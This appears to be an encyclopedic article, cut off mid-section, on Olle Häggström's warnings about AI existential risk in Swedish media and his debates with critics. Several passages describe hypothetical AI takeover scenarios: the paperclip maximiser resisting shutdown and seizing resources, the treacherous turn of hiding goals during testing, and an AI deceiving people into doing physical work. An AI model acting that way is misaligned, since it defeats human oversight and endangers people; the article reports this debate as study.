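# Olle Häggström on AI danger in Swedish radio, television and podcasts

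## Who Olle Häggström is and where Swedish audiences have heard him

Olle Häggström, born in 1967, is a Swedish mathematician and professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Since the 2010s he has warned that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. He has made this case to Swedish audiences on public radio, television and podcasts, and in books, newspapers and a long-running blog. In November 2026 the Norwegian newspaper Morgenbladet published a six-page profile of him. Häggström (2026) reprinted its opening in *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*. The newspaper's reporters wrote that few people in Scandinavia had concerned themselves with the threat from AI for as long or as intensely as he had.

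Häggström came to AI danger from mathematics, a distant field. *Curriculum Vitae* (Häggström, 2012) lists a master's degree in electrical engineering (1991), a doctorate in mathematical statistics (1994), a full professorship in 2000 and election to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in 2004. Most of his research is in probability theory, and much of it concerns percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random structures, such as the paths water takes through porous stone. His Chalmers profile page, *Olle Häggström*, lists 164 publications. Many are not about mathematics, and he had years of practice in public argument before he took up AI. His articles discuss climate sceptics who harass researchers, how to tell science from pseudoscience, and why schools should deal with religion in history lessons.

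Häggström (2025) writes in *Crunch Time for Humanity* that midway through his career, proving "obscure theorems" no longer seemed enough to him, and he set out to work on whatever issues were most crucial for humanity. By 2014 he was writing for the popular science magazine Forskning och Framsteg, where he discussed what happens when computers become smarter than people in *Vad händer när datorerna blir smartare än vi?* (Häggström, 2014). His book *Here Be Dragons* (Oxford University Press, 2016) covered AI among a range of technologies that could transform society, and he had not yet decided which would matter most. *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines", 2021, with a new edition in 2023) is a book about AI. By the time he started an English-language newsletter in 2025, he had stopped recommending the AI chapter of *Here Be Dragons*, which he calls very much out of date in *Announcing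 "Crunch Time for Humanity"*. His estimates of the time remaining had meanwhile shrunk from decades to years.

A few terms come up throughout this debate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects; AI is only one possible source. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, while a superintelligence far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, and it is the usual explanation for how superintelligence could soon follow AGI. AI alignment is the work of giving such systems goals and values compatible with human ones. A timeline is an estimate of how long AI will take to reach a stated level.

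Sveriges Radio is Sweden's public radio company, P1 is its national talk channel, and P4 is its network of local stations. SVT is the public television company. Häggström's documented radio appearances are mainly on national factual programmes on P1 and daytime chat shows on local P4 stations. On P1, *Studio Ett* is a weekday current affairs programme about an hour and forty minutes long, and *Vetandets värld* ("The world of knowledge") is a science programme from Vetenskapsradion, Sveriges Radio's science desk. On the P4 shows, a presenter may keep a guest in the studio for twenty minutes or more.

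Few transcripts of these broadcasts exist. The surviving record is mostly Häggström's own notes on his blog, Häggström hävdar ("Häggström claims"), which he has kept since 2011. He usually posted them on the day of the broadcast, often with running times and his blunt assessment, as a participant, of how it had gone. The notes are fullest for 2017, on the archive page that opens with Häggström's *Do not obey in advance* (2017). There may well have been broadcasts in years with no entry.

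### The autumn of 2017

The first dated entry is from 18 July 2017, when *Studio Ett* ran an item of just under twelve minutes, prompted by a remark by Elon Musk about AI as a threat to humanity. Häggström's fellow guest was the AI researcher Fredrik Heintz, who had appeared with him on P1 once before. The presenter also recommended *Here Be Dragons*.

Most of the broadcasts that followed in the autumn came out of a two-month guest researcher programme that Häggström organised, called "Existential risk to humanity". Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg hosted it from 1 September. Its guest professor, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher then at Oxford, opened it on 4 September with a lecture for a general audience on how threatened humanity is. A workshop followed on 7 and 8 September, with Sandberg and about a dozen other speakers. The public could attend, and the organisers put most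 of the talks on YouTube.

The visitors talked about more than AI. Häggström recalled that they discussed suffering a good deal, including the idea that extinction may not be the worst possible outcome, because people might colonise space and fill it with suffering on an astronomical scale. Swedish listeners who heard about the programme that autumn were thus learning of a new academic field that covered dangerous AI alongside other catastrophes.

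The press coverage began at once, with a Chalmers press release on 31 August and a large interview with Häggström and Sandberg in the daily Dagens Nyheter on 3 September. On 20 September, the radio show *Vetandets värld* devoted its twenty-minute broadcast, at ten past twelve, to the research programme. Häggström told his readers that he could be heard "a few times" in it, together with the guest researchers Sandberg, Phil Torres, Karin Kuhlemann and Thore Husfeldt. The five researchers shared the twenty minutes with a reporter's narration, so each had very little time. All five belonged to the research programme, so listeners would have heard differences of emphasis among colleagues more than any challenge to the idea that the subject deserved study.

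Two local stations followed the next day. On P4 Göteborg's mid-morning show, the presenter Stefan Livh talked with Häggström and Sandberg for nearly twenty-four minutes, twice the length of the *Studio Ett* item and with only two guests. P4 Västernorrland spent twenty-one minutes with another participant, the philosopher Karim Jebari, on his suggested top five existential risks. Häggström thought the list had given Jebari's segment a clearer structure and packed it with knowledge. He considered his own conversation with Livh cheerful and reasonably informative.

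By 13 October he was pointing readers to three further pieces of coverage. In November, after the programme had ended, he made two live broadcasts in two days, one on radio and one on television, according to a post of 14 November. In both he discussed humanity's future and some of the research the visitors had done in Gothenburg. On the radio he spoke again with Livh and mentioned that he was travelling to Stockholm later that day to hear the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dennett.

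Bostrom, born in Sweden, had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and a Swedish translation had come out in August 2017. The book did more than any other to make the danger of superintelligent AI a respectable topic. Häggström's review had said that it might prove the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides. Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness, thought the kind of risk Bostrom described was nothing to worry about. Christer Sturmark, head of the publishing house Fri Tanke, brought Bostrom and Dennett together to promote the Swedish translations of their latest books. The event was titled "The mystery of consciousness and thinking machines" and drew about 800 people.

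Häggström went to the seminar hoping that someone would press Dennett for his reasons for dismissing AI risk. In his view, Dennett had often dismissed it but seldom or never explained why. The next day he and Sturmark recorded a podcast, mostly about what Bostrom and Dennett had said, then about consciousness, AI and existential risk more generally. When Häggström linked to it on 7 December, he declined to review the seminar in writing and referred readers to the recording instead, saying the conversation had turned out fairly rewarding. Sturmark was hardly a neutral host, since the seminar was Fri Tanke's own event and the firm had published Häggström's *Riktig vetenskap och dåliga imitationer* ("Real science and bad imitations") in 2008 and would publish *Tänkande maskiner* in 2021.

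Only the July item in this run began with the news, when editors brought in two guests to discuss a celebrity's remark. From September onwards, the items originated with a university that had foreign visitors, a public lecture and a press release to offer, and a publisher that had translations to sell. That probably explains why existential risk got so much airtime in a year when most Swedes had never used anything they would call AI. It also meant that Häggström could appear as the host of a research programme, with colleagues beside him, which is easier than being one voice in a two-sided item.

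### Later appearances and other voices

After 2017, the appearances with a firm date are mostly on podcasts from other countries. In July 2019 Häggström was a guest on Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), the English-language podcast of the philosopher John Danaher. They discussed what Häggström calls AI risk denialism, along with the Omohundro–Bostrom theory and its weaknesses. According to this theory, sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to share instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, because these help them achieve almost any other goal. On 24 November 2023 he joined Klas Pettersen and the AI researchers Inga Strümke and Morten Goodwin for a 110-minute panel in Norwegian, Vett og vitenskap's *Om farer og muligheter med kunstig intelligens* (2023). In February 2026 he spoke for 46 minutes with Reid Blackman on Ethical Machines' *We May Have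 Only 2-3 years Until AI Dominates Us* (2026). Blackman introduced himself as someone who tends to dismiss claims of existential risk from AI.

By then, the media no longer needed a research programme as an occasion to cover the subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Häggström signed it, and the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU Journal, interviewed him within days.

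Max Tegmark, a famous Swedish-born physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who initiated the pause letter, also warned Swedish radio listeners about AI. On 1 August 2023, he presented an edition of *Sommar*, a Swedish public radio programme, and said that the AI then being built would probably wipe out all of humanity fairly soon. P1 had carried this claim in a science report in 2017, but Tegmark made it in a personal address. The Swedish AI commentator Mathias Sundin later used the line to portray Tegmark as a doomsayer. In *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, Häggström (2024) accepted the quotation and translation as correct but disputed Sundin's interpretation.

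### Who was setting the agenda

Researchers have tried to measure whether academics like these two led the Swedish debate or only took part in it, though for newspapers and not for broadcasting. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched a Swedish press archive for opinion pieces mentioning AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 and, after reading them, kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three of the team, with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science, divided the articles between them. For each article, they wrote a one-sentence summary, chose a label and decided whether the core argument concerned no risk, a short-term risk or a long-term risk.

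Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Industry and academia wrote the other 4 jointly. This mix is unusual for Sweden, where the parties have traditionally led opinion. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by Holmberg in which voters took their views on computers and robots from party representatives. They also cite evidence that Swedes consider an issue more important when the traditional news media cover it more. If so, it matters a good deal who writes in the opinion pages, and presumably who appears on P1.

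The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and most of the increase concerned short-term risks such as bias and lost jobs. Over the whole period, the coders put 31 articles in the short-term group, 32 in the group without risk and 11 in the long-term group, which included warnings of extinction. Academics wrote 8 of those 11 and co-wrote 2 more, while politicians wrote none. The published breakdown by type of author does not quite match its own totals, but the figures for academics do. Computer scientists were the largest academic group in the sample, but none of them wrote a long-term article. The long-term warnings came mostly from mathematics, economics and philosophy, and the same mathematician wrote all four from mathematics.

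That person, whom Bruinsma and colleagues do not name, is probably Häggström. They describe him elsewhere as a leading scholar in the national and international debate. One of the long-term articles, published in Göteborgs-Posten on 18 February 2023, accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, a charge that Morgenbladet later put in the headline of its profile of him. If the person is Häggström, he contributed to more than a third of the long-term warnings in the sample.

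The figures warrant some caution because the sample is small and the coders split up the articles without checking whether two of them would classify the same one alike. One coder, Moa Johansson of Chalmers, had also taken part in the debate. Six days after the Russian roulette article, the same newspaper published a piece she had co-written, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". She disclosed this, and a colleague coded her articles.

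The bigger problem is that the "long-term" category covered anything hypothetical or existential, regardless of when the writer expected it to happen. The Russian roulette article was classed as long-term, even though its claim that ChatGPT was only a small step from AGI is a warning about the near future. The study is a good measure of how rare the extinction argument was in Swedish opinion pages and how few people were making it.

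## What he says the danger is, and how hosts and other guests have answered

Häggström gave a full Swedish version of his argument at the Rausing symposium in Lund on 13 May 2025, to an audience that he knew included several doubters. Häggström (2025), in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's most fateful question"), began with medicine, citing two recent studies in Nature in which an AI system diagnosed patients better than doctors did, at least when both worked only through text. In one of them, doctors who could consult the system were less accurate than the system on its own. The same thing had already happened in chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he started a form of chess in which players could consult a program before each move. Interest in it collapsed in the late 2010s, when the human players no longer added anything.

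Häggström thinks the same thing may be about to happen in nearly every part of society. Organisations take people out of decisions because it is more efficient, and competitors that refuse on principle go out of business. In the end, people no longer steer society at all. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without any machine trying to seize power.

The better-known part of his case concerns superintelligence. He had set it out a year earlier as numbered premises in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024). He argues that in the not-too-distant future people can build a machine vastly superior to a human in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. Unless its makers ensure that its goals are closely aligned with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. If all this is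 true, people risk a conflict that could end humanity by continuing to build more capable AI without solving alignment.

### Whether anyone can build such a machine

Häggström's main evidence that such a machine is possible is the human brain. Evolution produced it through a crude local search, and he finds it bizarre to think that this search happened to reach the maximum possible intelligence. Engineers can copy evolution's methods and also use the brain as a template. He says this argument assumes that intelligence is a matter of processing information.

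The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt, who took part in the 2017 *Vetandets värld* programme on existential risk, accepted this much and still saw little to fear. In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The monster in Turing's library"), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Husfeldt (2015) asked readers to imagine a library of every possible computer program. Some volume must describe a mind far better than any human brain, but nobody could find it by searching the shelves. Even a program that only prints "Hello, world!" takes 23 characters. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are already 128^13, or about 2.5 × 10^27, possible programs of thirteen characters. A computer checking a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have got through less than a fifth.

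Husfeldt granted that evolution had found a path through the library to the human brain. But he thought nobody knew how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently, and that machine learning was unlikely to be one.

In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, Häggström (2015) praised the essay for avoiding the straw men and obvious fallacies he found in nearly every other critic. He answered that the library has structure, since otherwise programmers could never write anything useful. People can search it as evolution did, through small improvements, and use their intelligence to make bigger jumps. He agreed that many computational problems probably have no efficient solution, but did not see why building an intelligent program would require solving them.

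The two also disagreed about how much computation it would take to simulate a brain. Häggström expected it to grow roughly in proportion to the brain's size. In the comments, Husfeldt replied that he had never claimed exponential growth. He estimated that simulating Einstein would take 100 billion computers even if the computation grew only with the square of the number of neurons. When another commenter asked why it should be the square, he conceded that there was no particular reason. Husfeldt was right about exhaustive search, but nobody builds AI that way. On the larger question, later developments have counted against his view, because the leading AI systems all came out of machine learning.

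Häggström met a cruder version of the objection on 19 October 2017, on a panel at the European Parliament in Brussels where the main speaker was the cognitive scientist and author Steven Pinker. Another panellist, the computer scientist Peter Bentley, was sure that superintelligence would not happen. By Häggström's account, Bentley argued from experience that every new algorithm solves one specific problem and then runs into diminishing returns, so the next problem always takes more hard work. Häggström answered that the human brain already runs software that can handle open-ended problems. He also complained that Bentley had interrupted people and made faces while they spoke.

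That December the AI researcher Yann LeCun linked on Facebook to Häggström's report, and within a day it was the third most-read post in the blog's history. LeCun compared the worry about AI to fearing, in the mid-1800s, that cars would destroy humanity because nobody knew how to build brakes. Häggström replied that cars do not copy or improve themselves, and that people would have stopped making them if brakes had proved impossible. For the comparison to work, he said, LeCun would have to show that AI cannot improve itself in a runaway loop, and LeCun had offered no argument for that.

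By the time of the Lund lecture, doubters were more likely to say that language models only predict the next word, or that their networks only multiply matrices. Häggström replied that Einstein was intelligent even though his brain consisted of atoms, every one of them completely stupid. The example shows that a whole made of simple parts can be intelligent, but not that any particular language model is. Judging that requires looking at what the model can do. In response to the objection that models make silly mistakes, he asked anyone in the hall who had never said anything stupid to raise a hand.

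He also told the audience that he and others had overused the term AGI, which he said encourages people to dismiss AI as long as it fails at anything a human can do. In his view, an AI could take over with only enough of the relevant skills, such as language and programming. He doubts that it must learn to tie a shoelace first. He also thinks it would not need advanced robots, because it could persuade or deceive people into doing the physical work.

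### Why second place could be fatal

In Lund, Häggström described superintelligence as a new species that would make humanity only the second most capable and intelligent species on the planet. He warned against assuming that this would end well for humanity. He made the same comparison on Reid Blackman's podcast in February 2026, arguing that AI more intelligent than people would dominate us much as we dominate other species. Husfeldt had used it too, writing that our future would depend on a superintelligence's decisions roughly as the future of gorillas depends on ours.

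The comparison is weak on its own. People crowded out other species while pursuing food, land and safety, which evolution made us want. A machine has no such history, so greater ability alone gives it no reason to harm us. Michael Shermer, the founder of the American magazine Skeptic, argued in a 2017 article that most predictions of AI doom rest on a false analogy with human nature, because humans have emotions such as aggression and computers do not.

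Häggström replied to Shermer on his blog on 19 September 2017, using the example of a heat-seeking missile. If the missile detects something warm ahead and slightly to the left, it steers slightly to the left. By Shermer's reasoning, it could not do this because steering at a target requires aggression, which a missile lacks, and so nobody would need to worry about missiles.

The reply works against Shermer, but somebody did design the missile to hit things. Häggström is worried about a machine that nobody designed to hurt anyone. His usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from Bostrom in which engineers give a superintelligent AI the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that it could make more with more raw material and computing power, so it sets about acquiring both. It also works out that it will make fewer if somebody switches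 it off. People might do that, and their bodies consist of atoms that could become paperclips. Wiping out humanity would therefore be an efficient way to make more paperclips, and the AI could do it without hating anyone.

The Omohundro–Bostrom theory, named after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom, generalises the example. It combines two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with different final goals would share some instrumental goals. Häggström lists self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources and protecting the final goal from change.

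In Brussels, Pinker asked why anyone would program a machine with bad goals, and why anyone would be stupid enough to program in self-preservation at all costs. The second question annoyed Häggström, who about twenty minutes earlier had sketched the Omohundro–Bostrom theory, in which self-preservation emerges without anyone programming it in.

Häggström wrote that Pinker did not appreciate how extremely difficult it is to choose good goals. He argued that a small error in specifying human values can have disastrous results, and that only a tiny fraction of all possible sets of values give any priority to human welfare. Husfeldt agreed, and illustrated the problem with the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders an enchanted broom to fill a bathtub. He suggested that a superintelligent broom would probably kill the apprentice and throw the body in, because the body is 70 per cent water. Leading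 AI companies want to solve the problem, but Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had presented a convincing plan.

Pinker also said that people who imagine AI taking over are picturing a typically male psychology, and that a machine might just as well be more female and compassionate. Häggström thought the distinction between male and female was barely more relevant to AI than to the next exoplanet astronomers discover. He gave a more useful reply to Shermer, who had borrowed the same idea. He said that a harmless scenario, even an equally likely one, does not show that the dangerous one will not happen.

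The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticized the theory itself in 2021. They argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that they confuse facts with values, because the machine may understand what humans consider wrong and still not care. Philosophers who think that any rational being who grasps a moral truth is moved by it would not accept that answer. Häggström admits that the theory is not settled as a mathematical theorem is, and says only that it has withstood more than a decade of scrutiny.

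Another difficulty is what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An AI whose goals clash with ours has reason to hide them until it is strong enough to win, so good behaviour during testing proves little. Taken to the extreme, this argument leaves no obvious way to rule out that a superintelligence already exists and is waiting to act. Häggström credits the philosopher John Danaher with pointing this out in a 2015 paper that likened AI doomsayers to a school of religious thinkers. He called the parallel disturbing, understandably, since a danger that is expected to stay hidden is hard to test for.

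### Whether to worry before anyone knows

Häggström does not claim to know that the catastrophe will happen, or when, but he argues that it would be reckless to take this uncertainty as a reason to assume that superhuman AI is impossible or at least decades away. In *Here Be Dragons* he had said that decision-makers need probabilities. The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) questioned this in his review of the book in Filosofisk tidskrift. He granted that probabilities may be desirable but pointed out that decision theory also includes rules for choosing without them. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule would fit Häggström's conclusion quite well, and Husfeldt came close to the same conclusion by similar reasoning. He admitted that he was betting civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he could not define, and that it might be wise to take Bostrom's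 worry seriously after all.

Pinker thought that even talking about the danger did harm. He said in Brussels that the public already has nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more global threat may make people give up on the future. Häggström answered that if the risk is not real, nobody should waste time on it anyway, so the point about overwhelmed citizens adds nothing. If it is real, he argued, Pinker is advising people to ignore something that may kill them all. And if nobody is sure, the response that best fits the Enlightenment values Pinker champions is to discuss the matter openly and find out whether the risk is real.

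Many researchers in AI ethics, who work on problems such as bias, privacy and misinformation, have a more practical complaint than Pinker's. They say that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from harms happening now. The article on scaremongering that Moa Johansson co-wrote made a similar charge in Sweden. Häggström treats this as an empirical question, since interest in one kind of risk could also raise interest in the other. He cites a 2023 survey of the evidence by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after the extinction warnings of that spring. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about extinction risk became more willing to support work on present harms.

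Häggström does not call either result conclusive, and ChatGPT was drawing attention to every kind of AI problem at the time. The Swedish opinion pages also contain little evidence for the complaint. Most of the growth that Bruinsma and colleagues found there in 2023, the year of the pause letter, concerned short-term risks.

Adam Wickberg, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* (2023) that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. He pointed to OpenAI's stated aim of building AGI and to the promise of its chief executive, Sam Altman, that enormous growth would follow. In his 2024 essay, Häggström replies to a stronger claim than Wickberg's, that people raise the alarm on purpose to distract from real problems, and calls it a conspiracy theory.

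Wickberg's point does not require a conspiracy, because a company can profit from a fear that others sincerely hold. The point has more force against Häggström's evidence about timing, which rests partly on what people in and around the AI companies believe. Those people know the technology best, but many of them also have a financial interest in making it seem powerful. The point does not challenge the premises about ability and goals.

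Häggström sometimes discusses his opponents' motives too. In October 2023 he debated the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum on a panel, and he cites the debate as a typical case of objections that don't hold up when examined. He argues that because critics like her keep offering weak arguments or none, it is fair to look for psychological explanations of why they dismiss the risk. He had disliked it when Pinker speculated in Brussels that people who warn about AI were competing for status and research grants, but he would presumably say the difference is that he had answered the arguments first. In July 2026 he looked for a disagreement of substance, suggesting that the deepest split may be between two views of what makes AI dangerous, rather than between optimists and critics.

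### Twelve minutes on *Studio Ett*

All these objections came up in print, online or on a stage. The radio exchange that Häggström criticised in most detail was the July 2017 *Studio Ett* item on Elon Musk's warning, with Fredrik Heintz as the other guest. It began about an hour and nineteen minutes into the programme, and Häggström joined remotely from the countryside.

Häggström wrote the same day that the item included some points about safety and risk, but could have been much better if the programme makers had been more professional. He thought they had prepared and structured the discussion rather poorly. He had offered to test his connections beforehand, but the technicians declined, with what he called obvious consequences on air. He also objected to Heintz's closing remark that Sweden had to pull itself together to keep up with developments. He found it almost undignified to reduce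 a question that might decide humanity's future to a narrow national one.

This is Häggström's own account, written while he was irritated, and Heintz may remember the item differently. A Swedish current affairs programme has good reason to ask what AI means for Sweden, and a country with little expertise of its own will probably have little say over how others make AI safe. Still, as Häggström reports it, the closing remark addressed none of his premises. It also conflicted with his concerns, since he regards the race between companies and between countries as a main obstacle to making AI safe. He mentions no challenge from the presenter.

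The Swedish exchanges on record since 2023 took place in print and on panels. In January 2026 Häggström responded to an article by Nette Wermeld Enström with an essay in the online magazine Opulens, arguing for curbing the race to superintelligence. The author Patrik Stigsson replied on 10 February in a piece headlined with the question of whether AI is a threat.

### Fears and prophecies

Häggström also objected to the title of a panel he was invited to join, "AI: opportunities and fears", and agreed to come only if the organisers changed "fears" to "risks". He felt that the original title made the danger sound like something in his head, and he wanted to talk about facts and evidence. The organisers accepted. The Brussels seminar had a similar title, which asked whether we should fear the future.

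The same thing happens to him in private. When he tells friends what he thinks about AI, they sympathize with how hard it must be to live with such a fear. This annoys him, because they treat his state of mind as the problem. But he admits that he would probably sound just as condescending to a religious friend who feared that a sibling would burn in hell.

He has a point about the word "fears", which describes the person who gives the warning. A listener can sympathise with that person without considering whether the warning is true. In November 2017 he had made a related complaint about the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who called a film about killer robots sensationalist. Häggström wrote that a terrible scenario is sensationalist only if it is also far-fetched. But he does not avoid emotion himself. In *The fog is thick*, he calls the title of a talk he gave in Stockholm in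 April 2026 "deliberately melodramatic". The full title goes on to mention a precipice that may be near, and he says he chose it because it fits the situation.

The dispute over Max Tegmark's *Sommar* programme was about whether he had warned of human extinction or predicted it as a certainty. Mathias Sundin quoted the forecast of extinction and wrote that it came with no "ifs or buts", only certain doom. Häggström went through the recording and noted the times of Tegmark's qualifications and more hopeful passages. Tegmark says "antagligen" ("probably") 1 minute and 37 seconds into the programme, and less than half a minute later he asks what people can do today to change direction. Just before the four-minute mark, he compares humanity to a child cycling towards a cliff, with billions of promising years ahead if it avoids the edge. Near the 55-minute mark, he describes a superintelligence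 under human control that would cure all diseases, lift everyone out of poverty and stabilise the climate.

Häggström shares this position. He refers Swedish readers to the extra chapter in Fri Tanke's *Tänkande maskiner* (2023) for a summary of his views. The chapter describes possible outcomes ranging from almost unlimitedly good to extinction.

The sentence Sundin quoted shows that he was wrong about certainty, though he was right that the forecast was extreme. "Probably" normally means more likely than not, and Tegmark told a general audience in the first two minutes that humanity would probably die out soon. Anyone who switched off early would have missed the detailed account of the good future, which came more than fifty minutes later. Häggström also overstated his case when he accused Sundin of simply lying, since Sundin had printed the word "probably". The standfirst of Sundin's Quillette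 article, *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, has a better objection, that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it will happen. Häggström could agree, since he bases his case on claims about what machines will be able to do and what they will aim for.

A reader commented under Häggström's post that he, Tegmark and Sundin were perhaps just playing different roles in a game, and that all three were probably rather worried. Häggström replied that the conflict was deeply serious and that, with humanity's survival at stake, he found it almost offensive to call it a game.

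## How his message changed between the 2010s and the 2020s

In October 2013 Häggström invited a critic, the Uppsala University applied mathematics professor David Sumpter, to write on his blog. Sumpter argued that talk of an intelligence explosion was nonsense because no data supported it. He imagined someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees the first wheeled chariot and predicts flying machines that drop bombs. The prediction eventually comes true, but in Sumpter's view the neighbours are right to ignore it, because the chariot gives them no evidence that such machines will exist.

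Häggström (2013) replied the next day. He used the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion is likely "around 2100" as an example of a claim that nobody could test directly, not as his own forecast. He compared it with long-range claims in climate science, which researchers accept because they can derive them from things they can test. He called himself agnostic on whether an explosion was likely at all.

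Sumpter had also argued that an explosion must be very improbable because it is so much harder to achieve than, say, a robot that stays upright in a gust of wind. Häggström answered with the example of a half marathon he had finished in all sixteen attempts. He put his chance of running the full 21 kilometres at 0.97 and his chance of running the first 500 metres at 0.995, even though the full distance is many times harder.

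### One danger among several

Häggström recalls that when *Here Be Dragons*, which covers AI as one of several topics, came out in 2016, he believed the great AI transition was most likely at least decades away. It therefore seemed somewhat abstract to him, though he had been reading about the danger for years. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, Häggström (2024) says he discovered Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American pioneer of alignment research, in 2008 or 2009. If any single text convinced him of the "unique importance" of AI safety, it was a paper Yudkowsky published in 2008.

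In November 2017 Häggström wrote that his talks on the future of AI usually presented autonomous weapons as the most urgent problem. He and thousands of other scientists had signed an open letter about them in 2015, and he often quoted its warning that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". According to the letter, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, unlike nuclear weapons, so every major army could mass-produce them, and they would soon reach terrorists and dictators.

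Autonomous weapons do not require superintelligence, and the bad intentions come from the people who use them. Häggström could therefore call them the most urgent problem and still think superintelligence might do more damage in the long run. But listeners who remembered only one warning from his talks that year may well have remembered the one about these weapons.

### "Not imminent"

On 27 October 2017 Häggström published a short post, *On Tegmark's Life 3.0*, about Max Tegmark's new book. Tegmark remarks in the book that "virtually nobody" expects superhuman AI within the next few years. Häggström (2017) agreed that nearly everyone in the field says this, "including myself", but he had been "quietly wondering for some time" what the evidence for it was.

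He had just read Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which lists the reasons leading AI researchers usually give for thinking AGI is decades away. They do not know how to build it with present tools, they find every advance exhausting, and they see each day how stupid their systems still are. All this could be just as true five years or one year before the breakthrough, so it is little guide to when AGI will arrive. In an extract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *October 2017 newsletter*, Yudkowsky added that people would probably know no more than this until "very near the end", so they would have to decide whether to act without knowing how much time was left. The argument removes a reason to believe that AGI is far off without showing that it is close.

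Häggström then speculated about why Tegmark, who reports the consensus without quite endorsing it, might have kept quiet about the weak evidence if he had noticed it. AI futurology can sound weird, so a speaker may want to sound level-headed by saying that a breakthrough in the next few years is unlikely. Creating panic would probably also have been useless, because nobody seemed likely to solve alignment in just a few years. Häggström added that perhaps the same reasons should have stopped him from writing the post.

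This affects how to interpret his broadcasts that autumn, some of which came before the post and some after. If he told listeners that a breakthrough was not imminent, that is only weak evidence of how sure he was, since he has explained why a person might say so without good grounds. This does not mean he secretly expected AGI at any moment, because someone can think AGI is most likely decades away and still doubt that anyone can rule out its arrival within a few years. He also published his doubt on an open blog, though in English, and P4 Göteborg listeners had no particular reason to look for it there.

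In December DeepMind, Google's AI company, announced that its program AlphaZero had taught itself chess within hours, given only the rules, and had then beaten Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Häggström had been involved with chess for decades and admitted that he might be overreacting, but the news made him consider revising his view of how fast AI in general was advancing. His documented broadcasts from that year all came before the announcement.

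### From decades to years

Häggström says his timelines shrank gradually from about 2019. He doesn't say what started this, but in February of that year OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that impressed him by recognising and continuing almost any genre of text. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI. He writes that he only then realised he had to take timelines "measured in years, not decades" seriously.

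His book *Tänkande maskiner* shows the change in print. In the first edition, from 2021, he wrote that AGI might take a century or more, or a few decades. He thought it unwise to dismiss the views of OpenAI's staff, whose median estimate in an internal poll was 15 years. In September 2023 he finished *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* ("Developments 2021–2023"), the new edition's afterword, published by Fri Tanke. He was still very uncertain about the timing, but now placed most of the probability much earlier. He wrote that the breakthrough might not come until the 2030s or 2040s, or even later, but that it could very well come before 2030.

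He gave several reasons. Models had kept improving as they grew and were trained on more data, and he now had much more faith that this method could lead all the way. The analyst Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report he considered the most thorough work on the question, had moved her median estimate from 2050 to 2040. Another analyst, Tom Davidson, had modelled how AI progress attracts investment and produces tools that speed up further AI research.

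His timeline shortened between the two editions partly because he was estimating a different event. In 2021 he was asking when AGI would arrive, but by 2023 he was asking when AI would have enough of the skills needed to take power, which is a lower threshold.

He was bolder in an interview in late March 2023 than in the book. He told a reporter for the GU Journal article *AI – a threat or reliable!* that AGI could be 20 or 30 years away, but would most likely arrive "within a decade or even next year". AGI did not arrive in 2024. In the same article, Moa Johansson objected that ChatGPT was nowhere near general intelligence, and that making a neural network bigger would not necessarily produce superintelligence. Häggström still accepts that she may be right on the second point.

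As the dates moved closer, Häggström no longer had reason to separate the most urgent AI problem from the largest. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement by the Californian Center for AI Safety that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later he told an audience in Lund that he had come to see AI as the largest and most urgent question of all, ahead of others such as climate change. In November 2025 he started a Substack newsletter, Crunch Time for Humanity, which he called an experiment in reaching new audiences. He planned to keep his older blog for "lesser issues".

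### From living with the race to stopping it

His advice changed even more than his dates. In the 2021 edition, he called the wish to pull the emergency brake understandable but completely unrealistic, given AI's momentum and economic potential. He wrote that anyone who campaigned to halt AI would be rather alone against a whole world and should instead try to influence AI's direction.

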